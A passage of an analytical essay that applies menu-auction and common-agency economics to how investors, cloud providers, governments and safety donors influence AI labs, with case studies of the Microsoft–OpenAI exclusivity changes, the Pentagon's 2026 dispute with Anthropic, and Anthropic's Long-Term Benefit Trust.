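Bernheim and Whinston test this with a game in which two manufacturers bid to have a shop carry their products. Each states the profit it requires if the shop carries only its products, and the profit it requires if the shop carries both. The shop then chooses one manufacturer, both or neither. The result depends on three numbers, each of which is a total for the shop and the manufacturers it deals with:

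- Πᴬ is the joint profit if the shop deals only with A.
- Πᴮ is the joint profit if it deals only with B, and is no larger than Πᴬ.
- Πᶜ is the joint profit if it deals with both, after any losses because A and B do not coordinate their contracts.

The shop deals only with A if Πᴬ is larger than Πᶜ. If Πᶜ is larger, there are several equilibria, and both manufacturers do best in one where they share the shop. Each manufacturer then earns what its presence adds to the joint profit, and the shop gets the rest, Πᴬ + Πᴮ − Πᶜ.

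In an invented example, a lab replaces the shop and two cloud companies replace the manufacturers. The joint profit is 10 if the lab deals only with cloud A and 8 if it deals only with cloud B.

| Joint profit if the lab uses both clouds | Result | Cloud A earns | Cloud B earns | Lab earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The clouds share the lab | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | Cloud A has the lab to itself | 2 | 0 | 8 |

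The lab earns less when the clouds share it, even though joint profit is higher. If only one cloud can win, cloud A has to outbid the most that cloud B would pay for the whole lab, but neither has to bid as much if they can share it. In the first row, a lab that could commit to choosing only one cloud would raise its income from 5 to 8, while joint profit would fall from 13 to 10. So a lab might sign an exclusive contract without a supplier forcing it to.

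A lab with two cloud providers can always leave one idle, so using both should never be worth less than using one if the providers cooperate. Bernheim and Whinston conclude that a supplier needs an explicit exclusivity clause only when separate contracts would waste some of the joint profit, and they study two ways this can happen.

One case involves effort that cloud A can't observe. Cloud A might pay the lab a bonus when its models run well on A's chips. Cloud B could then insure the lab against losing the bonus, as the funders did in the earlier example, which would give the lab less reason to make the effort. If the loss from reduced effort exceeds the value of having a second cloud, the lab and cloud A do better without cloud B.

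The other case involves customers who come later. Suppose cloud B will build a large data centre only if it can sign a leading lab. If cloud A signs that lab exclusively, B doesn't build, and A can charge every later lab more. Cloud A and the first lab can split this gain, which is paid by later labs that had no part in the contract. Bork's argument fails here because the first lab doesn't consider the later labs' losses when it decides whether to sign.

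A ban on exclusivity wouldn't necessarily help the later labs. Bernheim and Whinston find that a supplier may instead shut out rivals with large minimum purchases or quantity discounts, which can be less efficient than an explicit exclusivity clause. They cite Virgin Atlantic's lawsuit against British Airways, which paid travel agents more if they sold many of its tickets or if its tickets made up a high share of their sales. AMD's warrant also pays more for larger purchases, but AMD is trying to break into a market that Nvidia dominates, so the warrant probably increases competition.

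### How Microsoft's exclusivity loosened

Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until early 2025. After that it kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new computing power before turning to anyone else. Such a right discourages other bidders even if the lab is free to talk to them, because a rival can spend months preparing an offer and win only if Microsoft doesn't want the business on those terms.

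On October 28, 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Less than a week later, OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with AWS. The two companies expanded that contract in February 2026, but Microsoft remained the only cloud company that could offer certain basic ways of connecting software to OpenAI's models. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive.

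These changes fit Bernheim and Whinston's model if OpenAI's need for computing power outgrew what one supplier could provide. Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed more than $1.4 trillion to AI infrastructure. At that scale, a second cloud provider adds a lot to the joint profit, so the providers too have more reason to share the lab.

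Bargaining power or competition law could also explain the changes. Jing writes that OpenAI threatened antitrust action over spending requirements it considered too restrictive, so Microsoft may have given up rights it wanted to keep.

OpenAI seems to have compensated Microsoft for each change, as Bork's argument would predict. Microsoft got the $250 billion order when it gave up its right of first refusal, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue when its licence became non-exclusive. The agreements changed several other terms at the same time, so these benefits weren't compensation for lost exclusivity alone.

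Looser exclusivity probably helps competition between clouds, but it may also speed up capability work. A lab that had to wait for Microsoft to build a data centre can now rent one from Amazon. A regulator who cares only about competition and a donor who worries about catastrophe could therefore disagree about whether to welcome the same contract.

### When the lab makes the offers

A lab that everyone wants to invest in might propose terms itself instead of choosing among its backers' offers. OpenAI had enough bargaining power to ask investors in one round not to back some of its rivals, and AMD was willing to give it shares in return for orders.

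In the three-plan example, the investor nets 6, the donor 3 and the lab 4 when the principals bid truthfully. Suppose instead that the lab publicly announces it will take the balanced plan if each of them pays it 5. It also announces that it will take the fast plan if only the donor refuses, and the paced plan if only the investor refuses. The investor gets 8 − 5 = 3 by paying and also gets 3, from the paced plan, by refusing. The donor gets nothing either way. If both pay when indifferent, the lab earns 10 instead of 4 but still follows the balanced plan.

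So changing who proposes the terms can change who gets the money without changing the lab's pace. This depends on the lab making its terms public and keeping its word. When it negotiates in private, the result can be quite different.

Suppose each of two cloud companies would earn 10 as the only seller of a lab's models, but only 4 if the other sold them too, because competition would lower prices. If the companies make the offers and can ask for exclusivity, one gets it and the lab earns 10. If the lab approaches each company privately and can't promise exclusivity, it will be tempted to sell to one for 10 and then to the other for 4. The first company foresees this and refuses to pay more than 4, so the lab sells to both and earns 8.

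The lab is worse off because nobody believes it will stop at one sale, so it may want a written exclusivity clause as much as its partner does. Customers would prefer no such clause, since they pay less when two clouds compete.

Real deals fall somewhere between these cases. OpenAI and Amazon signed a non-disclosure agreement in May 2023, nearly three years before the investment, and probably exchanged many proposals. The public parts of their contract show that Amazon could collect its shares at will, but not which milestones OpenAI agreed to. Other backers would have had to guess those milestones when deciding what to offer, unless OpenAI told them.

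The objection that labs set the terms is therefore strongest for funding and weaker for a cloud company that a lab can't quickly replace. An investor competing for a small place in a funding round will probably get shares at the lab's price and little say in its plans.

### How much power do the backers have?

Some people who have thought about investors' incentives suspect that investors now have little influence over the leading labs. If neither venture funds nor pension funds can change what a lab does, it hardly matters that venture funds may be more willing to take risks. On this view, studying the labs' own contracts and charters is more useful than applying general models of investors.

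The Amazon contract offers some support for this. Amazon's $50 billion bought it only about 5% of OpenAI, according to LiFO. The contract counts the OpenAI Foundation, the lab's nonprofit parent, as an affiliate, a term that includes those who control the company. No investor becomes an affiliate merely by investing, and the contract names Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon's own investment company among those this rule covers. This suggests that none of them expected its shares alone to give it control, though a legal definition can't prove that they have no influence.

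Microsoft's rights restricted what OpenAI could do. GeekWire notes that OpenAI could not develop products jointly with other companies until October 2025, and says this is probably one reason OpenAI didn't reach a deal with Amazon sooner. OpenAI and Amazon announced a joint product four months after Microsoft relaxed its terms.

A supplier can have this sort of power without holding votes. Jing describes a $45 billion agreement from April 2026 under which SpaceX, which also owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, supplies Anthropic with computing power. SpaceX could put pressure on Anthropic by raising prices or limiting capacity at a critical moment. It would also learn when Anthropic was planning large training runs. Most funders can't see a lab's training plans, so a cloud company is unusually well placed to reward or punish a lab for its pace.

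The same agreement could also make SpaceX compete less aggressively with Anthropic, since it earns money when Anthropic does well. Nvidia has a different conflict of interest, because it could send scarce chips first to the labs it has invested in. Jing says there is no public evidence that it has done so.

The evidence shows that large backers have influenced where labs buy computing power and whose products they help to build. The evidence is much weaker on whether backers have changed how long a lab tests a model or how fast it develops the next one. Microsoft's restrictions may have slowed OpenAI by limiting its supply of computing power, although Microsoft wanted OpenAI to succeed as much as any other investor did.

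Backers could also influence a lab's pace even if no contract mentions it. A lab that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars has to keep raising money, and its managers can guess what the next investors will want to see. An outsider who read every existing contract would miss this pressure, because it comes from deals the lab still hopes to make.

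## How do governments reward and threaten labs?

A lab that turns down an investor's terms is no worse off than if the investor had never made an offer. But a government can fine, ban or blacklist a lab that refuses its terms, which can leave the lab worse off than if that government did not exist.

### Threats as offers

In Bernheim and Whinston's menu auction, each principal i has a floor, kᵢ(s), on its offer for plan s. Being able to punish the lab lowers that floor, so a ministry that can fine the lab up to 10 for a plan has a floor of −10 for that plan.

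Suppose a ministry wants a lab to drop its limits on military use of its models. With invented numbers, the ministry would gain 4 from the change and the lab would lose 6, partly because staff and customers would trust it less.

| | Ministry can only pay | Ministry can fine the lab up to 10 | Ministry can blacklist the lab, at a cost to the lab of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab does | Keeps its limits | Keeps its limits and pays a fine of 6 | Drops its limits |
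| Lab's payoff | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Ministry's payoff | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose keeping its limits is worth 6 to a lab, and having the lab drop them is worth 4 to a ministry. If the ministry can only pay, it will offer at most 4, and the lab will refuse. If the ministry can also impose fines, it does best to charge the lab 6 for keeping its limits. The lab is as well off paying the fine as dropping the limits, and the ministry prefers 6 in cash to a change worth 4. Keeping the limits is still efficient because the fine only moves money, but the lab loses 6.

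Blacklisting does more damage because the ministry doesn't collect what the lab loses. The ministry also can't lawfully take money to call off the blacklisting, so it can use the threat only to get the limits dropped. The lab gives in because 6 is less than 10, and the total falls by 2.

The lab's other principals can change this result. If customers would pay the lab 5 more for keeping its limits, dropping the limits would cost it 11, and it would accept the blacklisting instead. A ministry that knew this would have no reason to make the threat, because carrying it out would gain it nothing and might lose it a supplier. So when everyone knows everyone's payoffs, a ministry shouldn't end up blacklisting a lab, yet the US Defense Department blacklisted one in 2026.

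### The dispute over military use of Claude

Most of the facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out a largely undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

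Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the department's use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for AI surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, so rival labs faced the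 same demand.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

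Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. His department issued formal designations under two laws in early March.

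The threat was much larger than the reward. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the reward. Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate, but over a hundred business customers contacted it about the sanctions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

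Hegseth's order to contractors also pressured Anthropic's other principals. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the military and are among Anthropic's largest backers. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between their military business and Anthropic. In a menu auction, each principal decides independently what to offer, but here one principal tried to stop the others from offering anything. Lin found that the law gave Hegseth no authority to do this.

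OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the sanctions. In a memo to his staff that the press later obtained, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

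When a ministry can easily switch to a lab's rivals, its threat to punish the lab is easier to believe, because it would lose little by carrying it out. But it also gains less from making the lab give in. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, which would have been a good reason to buy from them instead.

### Two courts, two rulings

Because the department had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts.

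| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The orders by Trump and Hegseth, and a designation under a 2010 defence law | A designation under a 2018 procurement law |
| Early ruling | The court blocked the sanctions on March 26 | The court refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by two votes to one, September 25 |
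| Latest reported status | Ruling still in effect on September 25 | Request for a rehearing undecided on November 20 |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo justifying it, had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. She left the department free to buy AI from another supplier.

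The appeals court in Washington considered a narrower question and upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that this law doesn't require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block authorised military work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

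The department's worry is a version of the hidden-action problem, because a buyer can't see everything that training has put into a model. The department tests each new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. Testing could still miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, but this would be a reason for caution about every lab, and the department designated only one.

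The department also had a reasonable complaint about control. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department phone them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. No commander would want to depend on that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

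On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

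For now, the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him objecting that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much wider than the two in the court record.

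### How well the model fits

In the menu auction, courts help to set kᵢ(s), the worst that a principal can impose. Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The Washington ruling left the exclusion from defence work in place. A lab deciding whether to resist has to guess how courts will rule. If it faces a loss of $4 billion and thinks there is an even chance that a court will block it, a lab that cares only about its average income would treat the threat as a loss of about $2 billion.

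A lab's principles are harder to fit into the common agency model. We can count them as part of the lab's cost d(s), but if we infer the size of that cost only from the lab's refusal, it can't explain the refusal. In this case there is some independent evidence. Anthropic told the department that the limits were essential to the purpose for which it was founded. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier, so he was evidently willing to lose the $200 million agreement, though we can't tell from this whether he expected the rest of the penalty.

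Refusing may also have helped Anthropic with customers, recruits and some investors. The company raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* describes as the largest sum ever raised in a stock-market debut. The listing shows that the exclusion did not deter investors, but not whether the refusal attracted any.

The menu auction model also covers only one round, while a ministry deals with many labs for years. Suppose blacklisting one lab means a loss of 5 for the ministry but persuades two others to drop limits they would have kept. If each change is worth 4 to the ministry, it gains 3 overall even though the first lab never gives in. Lin's finding that the government wanted a public example fits this explanation. Anthropic made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, which Varona (2026), in *Anthropic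 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, summarises as a warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The model fits politics least well. It assumes that a penalty depends on the plan the lab chooses, but Lin found that this penalty depended largely on what Anthropic had said in public. The government disagreed, saying it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It also said it would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that giving in on February 27 would not have saved the company. A lab has no reason to give in to a threat if it will be punished anyway.

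### Several governments, several demands

Other parts of the American government kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. In April 2026 White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it. The NSA belongs to the same department that had declared Anthropic a risk, so it would be a mistake to treat even one department as a single principal here.

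The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, an official confirmed in September 2026. But the federal government has also tried to keep states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Several of those laws require more caution from labs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also regulates developers of frontier models. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the EU's AI Act.

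The EU's penalties can be far larger than New York's. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest New York fine would equal about half an hour's revenue, while the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion. If the lab could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a required step, New York's fine alone would not deter it. Bad publicity might, as might the risk that a violation in New York would alert regulators elsewhere.

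These demands conflict less directly than they seem to. The EU's act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and Anthropic already had separate models for national security work, so a lab can give an army one set of terms and the public another. The conflict is greater when a demand applies to the whole company. Trump's order cut off civilian agencies over a disagreement about military use, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by offering each agency different terms.

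A lab may also struggle to satisfy governments that all want safety but want different evidence of it. Each report takes time that staff could spend running tests. A regulator that considers only the benefit of its own reports will ask for too many, just as separate funders ignore the harm they do to one another's aims.

### How weak rules can reduce safety

A rule can make a product less safe if it asks for too little from the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a lab that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it, for instance for medical screening. The game has four steps:

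1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the lab, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The lab brings the model to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to the final level, β₁.

Either firm can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, the revenue is rβ₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. The lab's safety work costs c₀β₀² and the specialist's costs c₁(β₁ − β₀)². To illustrate the problem, we set r to 4 and c₀ and c₁ to 1, and give each firm half of the revenue.

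| Rule | Safety from the lab | Final safety | Lab's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Specialist must reach 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Lab must reach 1.5 and specialist 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Without a rule, the lab and the specialist each add one unit of safety. If the lab did nothing, the specialist would still add only one unit, and the lab would lose revenue. Once the law requires a final level of 1.8, the lab can stop its own safety work and leave all of it to the specialist. The lab saves 1 in costs and loses only 0.4 in revenue, so the rule lowers safety from 2 to 1.8.

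In this example, a minimum for the specialist has no effect below 1.5, reduces safety between 1.5 and 2, and increases it above 2. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules reduce safety in a wide range of settings. For this to happen, the lab must be willing to do some safety work without a rule, and the specialist must be making a profit that the lab can reduce.

The last row shows how regulation can help both firms. Each normally does too little safety work because the other gets half of the benefit. A rule that binds both assures each firm that the other will do its share, so safety and both payoffs rise. A strict rule for the specialist alone achieves the same level of safety, but the lab takes nearly all the gains. In practice, the specialist would probably respond to such a rule by bargaining for a larger share of the revenue.

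Like Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, this one describes ordinary faults better than catastrophes. The EU AI Act and the RAISE Act both place duties on developers of large models, so neither leaves safety entirely to the specialists. The warning applies more to governments that want to regulate only the uses of AI and not the labs.

### When cheaper computing power helps

Governments can also support labs by making computing power cheaper, which can either increase or reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents an early model of this, in which competing developers divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. The paper calculates the equilibria numerically, so its results describe the cases tested and are not general proofs.

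When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes them safer only if performance scales faster than safety with computing power. Suppose doubling a lab's computing power doubled its performance but made it only slightly better at preventing accidents. A subsidy for computing power would then increase the danger, but it would reduce the danger if safety scaled faster than performance.

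A government could instead subsidise a single developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as low as the government likes, probably because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety. With smaller subsidies, supporting a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but supporting one that is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely. A government that gave cheap chips to the slightly more cautious of two labs could therefore do harm, even if it had judged both labs correctly.

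## What can safety-focused donors change?

Safety-focused donors can offer a lab far less money than investors or cloud companies can. But they can spend it in several ways, only some of which resemble bidding in a menu auction.

| Tool | Is it an offer schedule? | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grant tied to conduct | Yes | What the lab earns from each plan |
| Early equity | No, once the donor has paid | Who owns the lab, and who votes if the shares carry votes |
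| Board seat or veto | No | Who decides |
| Outside evaluators | No | What the other principals can see and pay for |
| Groups that press governments | No, though a government may then make offers or threats | What governments reward and punish |

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes two kinds of debt that could tie a donor's money to a lab's conduct. A lab doesn't have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it meets agreed goals, so a donor who lends $100 million this way is offering up to $100 million for good conduct. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. It works more like a fine, because the new shares dilute existing shareholders' stakes. The main concern raised in the chapter is that too few people may buy such debt to meet an AI company's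 needs.

A veto can influence a lab more than money can. Suppose the donor in the three-plan example has no money but can veto the fast plan. The veto moves the lab from the fast plan, worth 10 to the investor and nothing to the donor, to the balanced plan, worth 8 to the investor and 5 to the donor. But the investor loses 2, so it would gain by moving the staff and the work to a new company if the move cost less than 2.

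Outside evaluators make it easier for everyone to reward safety work. In the earlier example of five funders paying for a noisy safety score, their combined reward rate was 2. If a donor paid for audits that halved the variance of the noise, the rate would rise to about 3.4, even though none of the five would care more about safety. The audits need the lab's cooperation.

A donor can also help bring in a government. In the three-plan example, the lab moved to the paced plan when an agency bid on the public's behalf, and the agency and the donor together paid 7 for it. If the donor had persuaded the agency to bid through a campaign costing 1, the donor would have been better off as long as its share of the 7 was below 3. The danger is that the government will want something else, as the Pentagon did when it told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use.

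### A $30 million grant and a board seat

In the best-documented case, Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the foundation's reasons. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with another director. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment and future policy problems.

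Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work its money paid for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. It also hoped that a closer relationship would make safety research more respectable and attract more people to the field.

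Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was for general support, so no payment depended on a particular safety decision. The prospect of renewal was the closest thing to an offer schedule. After three years, the foundation would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a positive force for reducing risk and whether its own involvement was helping. That gave OpenAI some reason to listen, but by 2019 Microsoft was investing $1 billion, a hundred times what Open Philanthropy paid each year.

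The foundation also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, and Christiano became one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. These ties probably helped Karnofsky learn what was happening inside OpenAI but also made it harder for outsiders to trust his judgement of the lab.

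Karnofsky held his seat on OpenAI's board for a few years and was still a director when the company announced that Elon Musk was leaving the board. His influence there is hard to establish. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had reviewed the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky says that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is difficult to show what any one director changed. The account is sympathetic to Karnofsky and gives no example of a decision that went differently because of him.

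### When the board fired Sam Altman

On paper, few boards have been freer to put safety ahead of profit than OpenAI's was in 2023. OpenAI had for-profit subsidiaries with outside investors, but the nonprofit's board still controlled all of them, and its directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, not to shareholders. Investors had agreed to cap their profits, and OpenAI's website advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

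In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, the chief executive. Employees threatened to resign en masse, and Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year and supplied OpenAI's servers, promised all of them jobs. Outside investors began to withdraw from a planned purchase of employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left.

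The planned share sale gave employees a lot to lose. It closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the old price could sell them for about $2.8 million, but might have got nothing if the company had collapsed.

Employees and Microsoft threatened OpenAI's board more together than either would have alone. Without Microsoft, staff who left would have had to find employers with enough computing power to continue their work. Microsoft had the servers, but would have had few of the people who knew how to build the models if the staff hadn't joined it. Together they could have rebuilt much of OpenAI elsewhere, leaving the board in control of very little.

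The crisis shows that a board with full legal control can lose to people who can leave and continue the company's work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could delay a dangerous model, because the directors had removed a popular chief executive, which gave the whole staff a reason to act at once. A two-month delay to one release would probably have caused complaints, but not a mass resignation.

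OpenAI has since turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission. OpenAI said the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would receive a "significant" stake. The wording of Amazon's 2026 contract suggests the Foundation may still control the company.

Owning shares gives a charity money to spend on safety, but also a reason to hesitate before slowing the company down. A foundation that owned a tenth of a $1 trillion company would lose $1 billion for every 1% fall in the company's value. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that research on foundation-owned firms, which are more common in Europe, has found them fairly profitable and often able to resist short-term pressure. These firms seem to do best when the foundation's directors are independent of the firm's managers but think of themselves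 as the firm's owners.

### Why control of the board may not be enough

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company that it plans to make dirty. A shareholder with a tiny fraction of the votes won't feel responsible for the result and may sell even if she wants the company to stay clean. Managers foresee this and make the company more profitable, and dirtier, before any bidder appears.

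The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave large amounts of equity to employees and technology companies, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as shareholders do, and can also withhold labour or computing power that the lab can't replace. Startups don't have enough cash to pay these groups, so they pay in shares. A lab therefore can't easily avoid the problem by changing its charter.

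The chapter describes its account of events inside OpenAI as speculative. Employees' shares would have given them a financial reason to defend Altman, but they may also have acted out of loyalty or because they thought the mission would fare better under him. Equity doesn't make every employee want to move faster. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over its pace of development, and staff at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The argument is more convincing for cases where most employees think a safety decision threatens the company's survival than for their everyday preferences.

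### Early investors and a trust at Anthropic

Anthropic's early backers included people who worried about AI risk. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on the subject, among its first investors. Once such investors had bought their shares, they could no longer use that money to reward good conduct, so any lasting influence had to come from the terms of the investment.

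Some of those terms did concern who would make decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the 2021 documents for its Series A, an early funding round, provided for a committee that would later elect directors. Investors in that round accepted this limit on their control, though it is unclear whether any of them had asked for it. The committee became the Trust, five people with no financial stake in Anthropic who hold a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which those shares would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

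According to Anthropic, the Trust gained its majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In the earlier lobbying model, the Trust is a way to raise b, the weight the lab gives to general welfare, so that the lab might choose a slower plan without a donor paying for it.

But the Trust's control is less secure than its majority suggests. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors and the founders effectively control the other three seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that the Trust's fourth appointment needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects its founders to control. Head Topics is a weak source because software helped edit its story, but Reuters'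 *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is joining that committee. If Head Topics is right, the Trust can fill only three seats without the founders' agreement.

The Trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and has to work through the directors it appoints. When Anthropic announced the Trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. NPR reports that dissolving it now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. An outside investor therefore cannot dissolve the Trust just by buying up shares, and any one founder can block its dissolution.

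Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could still unite against the trustees in a dispute over, say, delaying a model for extra tests. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, or about $44 million each on average. If that total includes the founders' shares, the average would be nearer $17 million. At the $44 million average, a delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost each employee an average of $2.2 million.

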